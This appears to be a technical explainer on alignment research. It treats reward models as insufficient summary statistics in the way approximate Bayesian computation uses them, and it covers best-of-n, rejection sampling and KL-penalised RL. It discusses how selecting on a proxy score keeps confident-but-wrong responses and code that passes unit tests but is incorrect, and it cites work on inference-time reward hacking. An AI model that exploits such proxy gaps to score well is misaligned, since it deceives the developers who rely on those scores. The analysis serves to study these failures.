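# Reward models as insufficient summary statistics in accept-reject alignment schemes

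## What are approximate Bayesian computation and reward-based selection?

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) is a family of statistical methods for estimating an unknown quantity when a model is easy to simulate but its probabilities are too hard to calculate. A researcher guesses a value, runs the simulation with it, and keeps the guess if a short summary of the output is close to the same summary of the real data. The guesses kept serve as the estimate. Population geneticists developed the method in the late 1990s, and researchers in ecology, epidemiology, astrophysics and many other fields now use it.

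Reward-based selection is a way of getting better output from a language model. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a second program called a reward model scores each response, and a rule keeps those with high scores. Developers then show the selected responses to users or train the language model on them.

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) and reward-based selection both propose candidates, reduce each one to a summary, and keep or discard it based on that summary. Statisticians have studied for more than two decades how ABC fails when the summary loses information or the acceptance rule is loose. The question throughout is how much of their work applies to a reward model.

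### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics attaches probabilities to an unknown quantity θ. The *prior*, p(θ), gives those probabilities before anyone has looked at the data. The *likelihood*, p(D|θ), is the probability of getting the data D if θ were the true value. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the *posterior*, the probabilities after seeing the data:

p(θ|D) ∝ p(D|θ) · p(θ)

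(The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The right-hand side still needs dividing by a constant so that the probabilities add up to one.)

Sisson, Fan and Beaumont (2018), in *Overview of Approximate Bayesian Computation*, give an example from steelmaking. The number of microscopic particles visible in a flat slice of steel depends on their density in the block, which is unknown. Under the prior, every density from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The data are a count of 112 particles in one slice, and the posterior is the range of densities that remain plausible after the count.

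If the likelihood is available, we can draw samples from the posterior by rejection sampling. We draw a value from a convenient distribution g and accept it with probability f/(Kg), where f is the distribution we want and K is a constant large enough to keep the ratio from exceeding one. When g is the prior and f is the posterior, this probability is proportional to the likelihood, which measures how well the value explains the data.

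Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) is used when the likelihood p(D|θ) can't be calculated. It draws a guess θ from the prior, simulates a dataset z from the model, and keeps θ if z equals the real data D. The chance that z equals D is, by definition, p(D|θ), so ABC accepts each θ with probability equal to its likelihood, even though nobody has computed it. Sisson and colleagues tried this on the steel count. Of 5 million draws from the prior, about 25,000 reproduced the count of 112, and the resulting posterior agreed with the one from a conventional method.

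That is an acceptance rate of 0.5%, for a dataset of one whole number. With continuous measurements, an exact match never happens. One remedy is to accept near misses. In the steel example, accepting counts within 10 of the true count raised the acceptance rate to 10.5%, and accepting counts within 20 raised it to 20.5%, but the resulting posterior was visibly too wide.

### The ABC algorithm

Accepting near misses is not enough when datasets are larger. In a second example, Sisson and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations from a skewed distribution with four unknown parameters and compared whole datasets. The accepted guesses were far from the true values, because two sets of 1,000 random numbers practically never match closely point by point, even when the same parameters produced both. When they instead compared four well-chosen numbers per dataset, the true values were in the middle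 of the accepted guesses.

Hence the usual form of the algorithm, in which S is a function that reduces a dataset to a few numbers:

1. Draw a value θ from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset z from the model, using θ.
3. Compute the summary S(z).
4. Keep θ if the distance between S(z) and S(D) is at most ε. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat until enough values have survived.

The user has to choose the summary S, the distance, and the tolerance ε. The choice of distance matters when S has several parts on different scales, but it hardly matters when S is a single number, such as a reward score. In that case, which samples are accepted depends mainly on S and ε.

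Each of those two brings its own error. Martin, Frazier and Robert (2021), in *Approximating Bayes in the 21st Century*, separate them with the triangle inequality. Write p(θ|S(D)) for the *partial posterior*, the posterior of someone who has seen the summary but not the data, and p_ε(θ|S(D)) for what the algorithm really samples. Then

∫ |p_ε(θ|S(D)) − p(θ|D)| dθ ≤ ∫ |p_ε(θ|S(D)) − p(θ|S(D))| dθ + ∫ |p(θ|S(D)) − p(θ|D)| dθ

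The first term on the right comes from accepting near misses. Under mild conditions it goes to zero as ε does. The second comes from discarding part of the data and does not depend on ε. *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Approximate Bayesian Computation Estimators* (2015) also accounts for a third error, the noise from using finitely many draws, which more computing reduces.

Sisson and colleagues give an example in which one formula shows both errors. Suppose someone takes n measurements scattered around an unknown mean with known variance σ², starts from a flat prior, and summarises the data by the average of only a fraction ω of them. With a smooth acceptance rule (a bell curve of width ε instead of a hard cut-off), the ABC posterior has variance σ²/(ωn) + ε². If σ² = 1, n = 100 and ω = ¼, the exact posterior has variance 0.01, while the ABC posterior has variance 0.04 + ε². Even a perfect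 match on the summary (ε = 0) therefore leaves the variance four times too large.

### What makes a summary sufficient

A summary S(D) is *sufficient* for θ if it keeps all the information about θ in the data D, so that p(θ|S(D)) = p(θ|D) for every dataset and every prior.

A coin of unknown bias lands heads once in five flips, then twice in the next five. The total, three heads in ten, is sufficient for the bias. Given that total, the probability of each split between the two batches is the same for every coin, so the split gives no further information about the bias. Sisson and colleagues use this example, with every bias equally likely beforehand, to show that matching only a sufficient statistic also reduces the number of rejected guesses. An algorithm that must match "one, then two" accepts 3.8% of its guesses. One that matches only the total accepts 9.1% and samples from the same posterior.

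If we keep only the first batch, with one head in five tosses, the summary is insufficient. The posterior mean falls from 0.33 to 0.29 and the standard deviation rises from 0.13 to 0.16. More simulation cannot recover the information lost with the other batch.

Whether a statistic is sufficient depends on the question. The total number of heads is sufficient for estimating a coin's bias if every toss used the same coin. It is a poor summary for judging whether somebody swapped the coin between batches, because it leaves out how many heads came from each batch.

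Outside textbook models, short sufficient summaries are rare. Martin and colleagues remark that models complicated enough to need ABC lack one almost by definition. An insufficient summary adds what *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results* (2008) calls "another layer of approximation" on top of the approximation from the tolerance.

### How a reward model gets its numbers

People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So developers show an annotator two responses to the same prompt and record which one the annotator prefers. They then fit a score r(x,y), for prompt x and response y, to many such choices.

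The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

When two responses have equal scores, annotators are expected to prefer each one half the time. They are expected to prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time if it leads by one point, and 88% if it leads by two. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way to build a reward model, which is to add a small output layer to a pretrained language model so that it produces a single number, then adjust the whole model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the recorded choices.

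That formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves each predicted preference unchanged. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairwise data can identify only reward differences. Since annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A trained network will have some offset for each prompt, but the training loss is the same whatever that offset is.

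This matters for selection. Lambert describes two ways to pick training examples from a grid of scores, with a toy grid of five prompts and four responses each. Taking the best response per prompt gives one example for every prompt. Taking the five best scores overall gives two examples for the third prompt and none for the fifth. The second method compares scores across prompts, and the comparisons that trained the reward model do not settle how such scores should relate. (That is an inference from the formula. Lambert presents both methods as options.)

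Some scores don't come from human comparisons. For code and mathematics, developers often use a *verifier*, a program that runs tests or checks the final answer and returns pass or fail. Other developers have a language model grade responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. For selection, all of these methods are functions r(x,y) that turn a response into a number.

### Selecting by score

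Some notation first. The *reference model* π0(y|x) is the language model that proposes responses before any selection. The *goodness probability* q(x,y) is the probability that response y to prompt x is good by the standard its developers actually intend. It is a probability and not a yes or no because competent judges disagree. The *intended distribution* is the reference model conditioned on the response being good:

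π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · q(x,y)

If one could judge every response by the intended standard, one could easily sample from π* as in ABC, by drawing responses and keeping those judged "good". Judging every response this way is impractical, so the reward score is used instead. An *acceptance rule* a(r) gives the probability of keeping a response with score r, and the kept responses follow the *accepted distribution*, proportional to π0(y|x) · a(r(x,y)).

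The simplest rule is a threshold, where a(r) is one at or above some score and zero below it.

*Best-of-n* draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. A response is kept only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, but the procedure still fits the same form. If F(r) is the share of the reference model's responses to that prompt with scores below r, and there are no ties, the kept response has distribution n · π0(y|x) · F(r(x,y))ⁿ⁻¹, which is equivalent to accepting each response with probability F(r(x,y))ⁿ⁻¹. With n = 4, the top response becomes four times as likely as under the reference model, and the median response half as likely. Only the ranking matters, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt has no effect. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a soft version, which chooses among the n responses at random with a tilt towards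 high scores and approaches ordinary best-of-n as the tilt grows.

*Exact rejection sampling* keeps each response with probability proportional to exp(r/β), where β > 0 sets the strictness: the smaller β, the harder the rule favours high scores. The accepted distribution is then

π_β(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A per-prompt offset disappears into Z(x). *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) goes as far as to define the goal of inference-time alignment (improving responses without retraining the model) as sampling from this distribution.

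Rejection sampling can take a lot of computation. Turning exp(r/β) into a probability requires an upper bound on the score, and if that bound is far above typical scores, nearly every draw is rejected. The version in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) caps the acceptance ratio and, after a fixed number of failed tries, returns a fresh, unfiltered draw from the reference model. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) measures the computation in a toy problem where the rewarded region held about a thousandth of the base model's probability. Rejection sampling used 69 times the computation of a single draw, and a learned shortcut reduced this to 5.5 times.

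Papers in this field use "rejection sampling" for two procedures. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes it as "also known as best-of-N sampling". *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that many papers on language models use the term this way, although the classical method is a different procedure with a different output. Below, "exact rejection sampling" always means the classical method.

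Finally, developers can fine-tune a model on the accepted responses, which practitioners also call rejection sampling. According to Lambert, developers generate perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt, score them, select the best, and train the model to imitate them. The trained model then approximates the accepted distribution, with some fitting error. The sampling settings are also part of the proposal, so a model sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes its choices more predictable, is a different π0 from the same model at 1.0.

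### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian updating

Many developers do not select at all. They train the model by reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring responses directly. Pushed to its limit this would give a model that writes nothing but its highest-scoring response, so they subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference model:

J(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when they coincide and positive otherwise.

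The policy that maximises this objective is π_β, the same distribution that exact rejection sampling produces. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) spells it out. Substituting the formula for π_β into the objective gives

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π = π_β.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π_β as the posterior. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is then variational inference, which means fitting an adjustable distribution to a posterior. Filtering a model's output approximates a target of the same kind by sampling. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) restates the result with the reward as a log-likelihood. *Exponential families from a single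 KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form to control theory in the 2000s and concludes that the language-model literature largely rediscovered it.

The theorem makes π_β the right answer when the reward is taken as evidence, but it does not show that the reward is good evidence. π_β equals the intended distribution π* only if exp(r/β) is proportional to q(x,y) across all responses to a prompt, and nothing in the theorem or in Bradley-Terry training guarantees that. Korbak and colleagues call a reward model "always a proxy" and distinguish specifying the wrong target from approximating the target badly. These two failures resemble ABC's two errors, though Korbak and colleagues did not make that comparison.

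### Where such selection is in use

In the November 2026 version of the book, Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning. Lambert also reports that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation for each answer, often rely on techniques related to best-of-n.

Three recent papers use this kind of filtering. *Marathoner* (2026) ran a large model on software tasks inside three different agent programs, kept only the 40,820 runs that passed every unit test, and trained a smaller model on them. *WHALE* (2026) applies the same filter in a loop, in which the model trains on its own verified successes, produces new attempts, and trains again. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a project on weather questions, 31.7% of the runs by a model with 4 billion parameters earned full credit with the required tool, against 55.0% for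 a model with 27 billion. The project then kept at most two runs per question, preferring those with fewer errors, fewer turns and shorter responses, so selection did not depend only on the verifier's score.

Those three all use pass-or-fail verifiers. *RubricHub* (2026) is closer to the reward-model case. It pools responses from several models, scores each between 0 and 1 with a rubric, discards those that score below a threshold, and adds the highest-scoring response to the training set. Its prior is a mixture of models.

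### The correspondence, and where it breaks

No published work seems to connect ABC and reward models directly. Searches of arXiv up to December 2026 found no paper that treats a reward model as an ABC summary statistic. *ABC Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and *Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS* (2026) use ABC to infer how an agent's environment works, but they don't use the reward as a summary statistic. *Reliable Gradient-free and Likelihood-free Prompt Tuning* (2023) is the closest work on language models. It runs ABC over candidate prompts and accepts or rejects them by the accuracy they produce, without using a reward model.

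The table below is therefore an inference, assembled from the two literatures. There are two sensible ways to line them up.

| | ABC | First reading: the response is the unknown | Second reading: "good or bad" is the unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | parameter θ | response y | whether the response is good |
| Prior | p(θ) | reference model π0 | share of good responses among those the reference model gives to this prompt |
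| Simulator | model that turns θ into data | a verdict by the intended standard, "good" with probability q(x,y) | the reference model's good responses and its bad ones, as two separate sources |
| Data | observed dataset D | the stipulated verdict "good" | the response y |
| Summary | S(D) | score r(x,y), in place of the verdict | score r(x,y) |
| Acceptance | within ε of S(D) | rule a(r), usually a high score | none; the output is a probability |
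| Exact posterior | θ given D | intended distribution π* | goodness probability q(x,y) |
| Partial posterior | θ given S(D) | reference responses with the target score | share of good responses among those with this score |

The first reading follows the steps of the algorithm, which proposes a response, checks its score, and keeps or discards it. Korbak and colleagues have this reading in mind when they call the reference model a prior. But the reward score fits badly as a summary statistic, because ABC computes its summary from simulated data, whereas a reward model computes its score from the response, which in this reading is the parameter.

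The second reading has no accept step, but "sufficient" still has its textbook meaning. The data are the response, the unknown is whether the response is good, and the score is sufficient if it is as informative about that unknown as the full response. Both readings use the quantity q(x,y), which is the likelihood in the first and the posterior in the second.

Under either reading, ABC and alignment differ in where the target comes from. ABC starts from an observed dataset D, so its target S(D) is a measurement that the user does not choose. Alignment has no observed target score, so developers set one by choosing a threshold, n, or β, and they can choose badly.

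ABC also has a simulator that generates each dataset from a known θ, so a statistician can check the method against a million known cases overnight. The corresponding check on a reward model needs people to judge outputs by the intended standard. Lambert puts the cost of serious preference data at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The labels are also noisy, and Korbak and colleagues cite two early projects in which annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time.

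ABC and reward-based selection also differ in the shape of their acceptance regions. ABC accepts a simulated summary if it falls within a tolerance ε of the observed one, so a summary can be rejected for being too high or too low. Reward-based selection usually accepts the upper tail of scores, where no score is too high. Shrinking ε narrows the region around a fixed point, while raising the reward threshold moves the region towards higher scores. This difference disappears with a pass-or-fail verifier, because its top score is a single value. Keeping only the runs that pass every test is ABC with a tolerance of zero, and apart from finite-sampling noise, any remaining error comes from what the tests don't measure.

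## When is a single score enough, and what is sampled when it is not?

A reward model reduces a response of several hundred words to one number. This discards nearly everything about the response, but selection requires only the probability of keeping it, which one number can represent. Whether a given reward model is good enough depends on which responses it gives the same score.

A made-up example helps. Suppose a reference model answers a certain prompt in only four ways:

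| Type of response | Share under π0 | Goodness probability q | Reward score r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right and well explained | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2 |
| B: confident but wrong | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| C: right but clumsy | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| D: plainly poor | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

B reads as well as A, and the reward model scores the two alike.

Multiplying each share by its goodness probability gives 0.27, 0.02, 0.16 and 0.04. These add up to 0.49, so 49% of responses are good before selection. Dividing the four products by 0.49 gives the intended distribution π*: 55.1% A, 4.1% B, 32.7% C and 8.2% D. Some Bs and Ds remain because a minority of competent judges would call them good.

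We measure how far one distribution is from another by the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. This equals the fraction of probability we would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The reference model is 0.378 away from π*.

### Two numbers that would be enough

The goodness probability q is a sufficient summary of the response for judging whether it is good. Among all responses with q = 0.8, exactly 80% are good, so someone who knows only that q = 0.8 assigns the same probability of its being good as someone who reads the whole response.

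*Likelihood-free Model Choice* (Marin, Pudlo and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point about using ABC to choose among M competing models. The models' exact posterior probabilities form a sufficient summary with M − 1 numbers, since the probabilities add up to one. With two possibilities, good and bad, that is a single number. But the paper notes that nobody can calculate these probabilities in the cases where people turn to ABC. It describes a two-stage method that tries to get round this by estimating the probabilities with ordinary ABC, then using the estimates as the summary in a second run. The first stage still needs summaries of its own, and those may not be good enough.

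A reward model seems to be in much the same position. The ideal version of what it estimates would be sufficient, and the estimate inherits whatever its training missed. (This parallel is an inference. Marin and colleagues do not discuss reward models.)

Sufficiency also has to hold for every prior, and q changes with the prior. If ρ is the share of good responses among those the reference model gives to the prompt, Bayes' theorem says

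q/(1 − q) = ρ/(1 − ρ) · p(y|good)/p(y|bad)

The last factor, the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more often the response occurs among good responses than among bad ones. For type A it is about 9.4. Anyone who knows q and ρ can calculate the likelihood ratio and then redo the calculation for a different prior. *Simultaneous Causal Inference* (2014) credits R. Bahadur with recognising this equivalence, and adds that the likelihood ratio is *minimal* sufficient, meaning that no coarser summary is sufficient.

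The other number that would be enough is the density ratio w(y) = π*(y)/π0(y), which compares how often the target and the reference model produce a response. Rejection sampling from π0 needs only this ratio. It samples exactly from the target if it keeps each response with probability w(y)/K, where K is the largest value of w. This works for any fixed target, even one unrelated to a verdict of good or bad, provided the reference model can produce everything in the target and w has an upper limit. If groups of raters disagree about the target, each group has its own density ratio, and one score cannot in general serve them all.

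When the target is π* ∝ π0 · q, the density ratio w is q divided by a constant, so q and w carry the same information. In the example, w is 1.84 for A, 0.41 for B, 1.63 for C and 0.20 for D. With K = 1.84, the sampler keeps 54% of its draws.

*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for models that build their output in steps. If the scaled reward lies between −B and B, and v is the estimated value of a step, then keeping each proposal with probability exp(v − B) gives exact samples from the distribution that the value estimates define. But this can take an average of up to exp(2B) proposals per step, which is about 400 for B = 3, and B grows as the selection gets stricter.

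### Two conditions for exact selection

Real reward models output neither q nor w. To see what is required of an arbitrary score r, compare the accepted distribution with the intended one. Both contain the factor π0(y|x), which cancels, so they coincide if and only if, for some constant c,

a(r(x,y)) = c · q(x,y)

for every response that the reference model can produce to the prompt. The left side takes the same value for any two responses with the same score, so the right side must too. That gives two conditions:

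1. The goodness probability q is constant on each level set of r.
2. The acceptance rule a(s) is proportional to g(s), the mean goodness of the reference model's responses with score s.

The constant c affects how many draws the sampler rejects, but not which distribution comes out.

The first condition is a theorem from a different field. In *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) studied how to compare treated and untreated patients when treatment was not assigned at random. They defined the *propensity score* as the probability of treatment given everything recorded about a patient. Another score works just as well for matching patients if, among patients who share it, the treated and the untreated have the same mix of recorded characteristics. They proved that this happens if and only if the propensity score is a function of the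 other score.

For reward models, "good" replaces "treated" and "response" replaces "patient". A reward score is enough if and only if q is a function of r. If two responses share a score but differ in q, then learning which one we have changes the probability that it is good, so the score is not enough. If q is a function of r, the score already determines that probability, and the rest of the text adds no information about it.

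Under Rosenbaum and Rubin's theorem, a score can also be finer than necessary. It can give two equally good responses different values and still meet the first condition. Even a score that gave every response a unique number would meet it.

Reward models output numbers with many decimal places, so exact ties between different texts are rare and the first condition holds almost automatically. But an acceptance rule could exploit these small differences only by jumping up and down between neighbouring scores, and writing such a rule requires already knowing q for each response. The rules people use are smooth or step up once or twice, so they treat near-ties almost like ties. Under exact rejection sampling, a gap of δ between two scores multiplies the odds between the two responses by exp(δ/β), which is a change of 5% when β = 1 and δ = 0.05. In the example, A is three times as common as B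 under π0 and 13.5 times as common under π*, so correcting the odds would take a gap of 1.5β. In what follows, a level set can therefore reasonably be thought of as a narrow band of scores.

The example fails the first condition at score 2, where q is 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B. Mean goodness is 0.725 at score 2, 0.8 at score 1 and 0.1 at score 0, so by the second condition a rule should keep responses with score 1 slightly more often than responses with score 2.

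### Why correct ranking falls short

A correct ranking of responses implies that a should rise with the score, but not by how much. Suppose a better reward model scores A, C, B and D at 3, 2, 1 and 0, in the true order of goodness. No two types share a score, so the first condition holds, but the second still depends on choosing the right a. A threshold that keeps A and C gives 60% A and 40% C, which is 0.122 away from π*. Exact rejection sampling does not fit either, whatever the value of β, because each step down in score divides exp(r/β) by the same factor, while q falls by a factor of 1.1 from A to C, 4 from C to B and 2 from B to D.

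Training on comparisons does not supply the missing sizes by itself. Suppose annotators judge each of two responses good or bad independently, and state a preference only when exactly one of them passes. Then the probability of preferring y₁ works out to

q₁(1 − q₂) / [q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁)] = σ(logit q₁ − logit q₂)

where logit q = ln(q/(1 − q)). That is precisely the Bradley-Terry model with r = logit q plus a constant. A perfectly trained reward model would then have exp(r) proportional to the *odds* of being good, q/(1 − q), where exact sampling needs q itself. With β = 1, exact rejection sampling on this flawless score would produce 76% A, where π* has 55%, and would land 0.205 away from π*.

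Setting a = σ(r + b), with b chosen so that σ(r + b) = q, corrects the mistake. But b is the per-prompt constant that pairwise comparisons leave undetermined. Under this model of annotators, even with unlimited comparison data, the developers would need some absolute judgements ("is this one good?") to find b for each prompt. Real annotators surely behave less neatly, so this derivation shows only that a good fit does not guarantee the second condition.

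Particle physicists face a related problem because they can simulate collisions but can't calculate the probability of a given detector reading. Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2015) proved in *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* that if a score strictly increases or strictly decreases with the density ratio between two hypotheses, the ratio of the score's own densities under those hypotheses equals the original ratio. A classifier that orders readings correctly but on the wrong scale can therefore be fixed easily by simulating data under each hypothesis, recording how often each score occurs, and dividing one frequency by the other.

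If the classifier has the wrong level sets, calibration can't recover the density ratio. Cranmer and colleagues note that inference is then less powerful but still valid, because the physicist can measure how the flawed score behaves under each hypothesis and set the error rate accordingly.

The equivalent repair for a reward model is to have people label a sample of responses at each score, estimate g(s) from the labels, and set the acceptance rule in proportion to g(s). This satisfies the second condition but does not affect the first. It is also less reassuring than in physics, where a weak classifier may cause a particle to be missed, because a developer who relies on a weak score accepts the Bs along with the As.

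### What no rule can change

Take two responses, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt and with the same score s. Their odds in the accepted distribution are

π0(y₁|x) · a(s) / [π0(y₂|x) · a(s)] = π0(y₁|x) / π0(y₂|x)

The acceptance probability cancels within a level set of r, so any rule based on r keeps the proportions the same as in the reference model. In the example, A and B stay at three to one.

The argument covers every selection method discussed so far. Best-of-n changes the distribution of scores, but if ties are broken at random, the winner is an ordinary draw from the reference model's responses with that score. Filtering twice with the same reward model multiplies two functions of the score, and the product is also a function of the score. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the optimum is π_β, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the ratio of π_β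 to the base model as a function of the score alone. An actual training run does not reach the optimum exactly, so it may well shift the balance between A and B, but the reward does not push it towards A.

Philosophers know this kind of update as Jeffrey's rule. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, illustrate it with three tosses, grouping the eight possible outcomes by the number of ones. A person who changes their mind only about the number of ones gives each group a new probability and keeps the relative probabilities inside each group. Diaconis and Zabell treat keeping these relative probabilities as a condition that someone's new beliefs may or may not satisfy. Selection by score always satisfies it, but the intended distribution does so only if q is constant on each level set, which is the first condition again.

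The same invariance appears in published work on test-time computation. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the success rate of best-of-n when scores fall into bins and ties are broken at random. In the formula, the number of samples affects only the weight on each bin. Each bin's *precision*, the fraction of its responses that are correct, stays fixed, and as n grows the success rate converges to the precision of the highest bin. In the four-type example this limit is 0.725, the mean goodness at score 2.

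Iyengar shows that, for a verifier that accepts or rejects, the chance of submitting a correct answer after N tries is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of them, times the precision of acceptance. The rule r ≥ 1 accepts 60% of responses with a precision of 0.75, so the chance of a good response is 0.45 after one try and 0.70 after three, and it never exceeds 0.75 with more tries.

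Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested the pass-or-fail case on real code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They drew at least 200 solutions per task from each model on one benchmark of Python problems and 50 on another, kept those that passed the benchmark's original unit tests, and ran them through a much larger set of hidden tests. Some of the kept solutions failed, and the share of these false positives was higher for weaker models. Resampling can't lower that share, so a weaker model can't catch up with a stronger one if its passing solutions are correct less often than the stronger model's first attempts.

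That result also means that the mean goodness g(s) is not a property of the reward model alone. It depends on what the reference model puts into each level set. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for a verifier that passes every correct solution and a fraction ε of wrong ones. If a single attempt is correct with probability α, the share of false positives among the passing solutions is

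(1 − α)ε / [α + (1 − α)ε]

With ε = 0.1, this is 9% for a problem the model solves half the time and 91% for one it solves 1% of the time. A developer would have to work out the right acceptance rule again for each new model, or even for the same model at another temperature.

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, as the invariance requires. But the invariance holds for each prompt separately, and a training set pools many prompts. *Mining or Synthesis?* points out that heavy sampling lets through solutions to hard problems that would rarely have survived with few attempts. With one problem of each kind from the last paragraph and a single attempt at each, 23% of the accepted solutions are false positives on average. If the developer keeps sampling until each problem has one accepted solution, the figure is 50%. It rises because the hard problem makes up more of the data,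 while the composition of each level set stays the same.

### Splitting the error exactly

How much of the distance between the accepted and intended distributions can a better rule remove? Write p for the accepted distribution, and p(s) and π*(s) for the share of responses with score s under each. Any distribution over responses is the share of each score times the distribution among responses with that score. For p, the second factor is the reference model's own, π0(y|s), because no rule can change it. Logarithms turn the products into sums, and the KL divergence separates into two parts:

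KL(π* ‖ p) = Σ_s π*(s) · ln[π*(s)/p(s)] + Σ_s π*(s) · KL(π*(·|s) ‖ π0(·|s))

The first part compares the distributions of scores. A rule can make it zero by making p(s) equal π*(s), which requires a(s) to be proportional to π*(s)/π0(s). That ratio is g(s) divided by the overall good rate, so the requirement is a ∝ g, the second condition for exactness. The best available rule therefore satisfies this condition even when the first condition fails.

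The second part does not depend on a. Since π*(y|s) = π0(y|s) · q(y)/g(s), it simplifies to the average of ln[q(y)/g(r(y))] over the intended distribution. It is zero when q is constant on each level set and positive otherwise. Calibration researchers call the variation of q within a level set "grouping loss".

In the example, A contributes 0.551 · ln(0.9/0.725) = 0.119 to the second part and B contributes 0.041 · ln(0.2/0.725) = −0.053. C and D contribute nothing because neither shares its score with another response. The total is 0.067 *nats*, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Someone who sees responses drawn from π* and has to decide whether they came from π* or from the best score-based rule would gain an average of 0.067 nats of evidence for π* from each response, and would need about 45 responses to reach odds of twenty to one.

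The table compares several rules. For the good rate, a fresh judge assesses each accepted response.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Good rate | Total variation from π* | First part of KL (scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.490 | 0.378 | 0.262 |
| Keep r ≥ 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.133 | infinite |
| Keep r ≥ 2 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.725 | 0.408 | infinite |
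| exp(r/β), with the best β (1.41) | 0.504 | 0.168 | 0.165 | 0.162 | 0.636 | 0.208 | 0.091 |
| Best rule that never falls as r rises | 0.459 | 0.153 | 0.306 | 0.082 | 0.697 | 0.112 | 0.001 |
| Best rule based on r, a ∝ g(r) | 0.444 | 0.148 | 0.327 | 0.082 | 0.698 | 0.107 | 0 |
| Intended distribution π* | 0.551 | 0.041 | 0.327 | 0.082 | 0.773 | 0 | 0 |

The second part of the error is 0.067 nats for every rule in the table. Keeping everything gives a total error of 0.329 nats, and the best rule removes four fifths of that. So most of the error in this example comes from the choice of rule, even though the score does not distinguish A from B. With other numbers, most of it could easily come from the score instead.

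Both thresholds have an infinite divergence because they never produce a D, which π* produces 8.2% of the time. KL in this direction is infinite whenever a rule excludes an output that the target can produce. Total variation penalizes the exclusion less, and by that measure r ≥ 1 is quite a good rule. Tightening the threshold to r ≥ 2 lowers the good rate and increases the distance from π*, because it rejects C and keeps B.

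The best rule accepts score 1 more often than score 2, and few developers would set up a rule like that. If the acceptance probability must never fall as the score rises, the best rule accepts both scores with probability 0.75, their pooled goodness. This loses only an extra 0.001 nats in this example.

Closeness to π* and a high good rate are also different goals. The rule r ≥ 1 has a good rate of 0.750, against 0.698 for the rule that comes closest to π*. A developer who wants one acceptable answer, and doesn't care whether the accepted answers keep the variety of good ones, may reasonably prefer the threshold, though someone building a training set may care about that variety.

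The claim that no rule can reduce the second part depends on the direction of the divergence. KL(p ‖ π*), the direction that matches the reinforcement-learning objective, also splits into two parts, but it weights the loss inside each level set by p(s), how often the rule's output has score s. A rule can therefore reduce this loss by avoiding scores where good and bad responses mix. In the example, keeping only score 1 removes the loss completely and gives a good rate of 0.8, but the rule then produces only Cs. The odds inside the mixed level set are still three to one.

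### How this compares with ABC's partial posterior

ABC has the same invariance. Its accept step depends on a simulated dataset only through the summary, so parameter-dataset pairs with equal summaries keep the proportions in which the prior and the simulator produced them. This is why shrinking the tolerance leads only to the partial posterior, as Clarté, Robert and colleagues (2019) point out in *Component-wise Approximate Bayesian Computation via Gibbs-like steps*.

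The best score-based rule has a simple description in these terms. Under the second reading of the correspondence, where the unknown is whether a response is good, q is the exact posterior and g(r) the partial one. Exact selection keeps each response with probability q, and the best rule limited to the score keeps it with probability g(r). That rule puts the partial posterior where the exact one should be. (The theorems about ABC are published. Applying them to reward scores, along with the split above, is an inference from those theorems and from the ordinary rules of probability.)

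The bound that Martin and colleagues give for ABC's two errors is an inequality, so the errors may partly cancel, whereas the KL split is an equation and allows no cancelling. They also show that when there is a lot of data and both posteriors are close to bell curves, the summary term depends on the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a parameter. The term vanishes only if the summary has as much Fisher information as the full dataset.

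In ABC, one can remove the first part of the error by lowering the tolerance, without knowing the posterior in advance. In reward-based selection, that part disappears only when a matches g, and finding g takes human labels.

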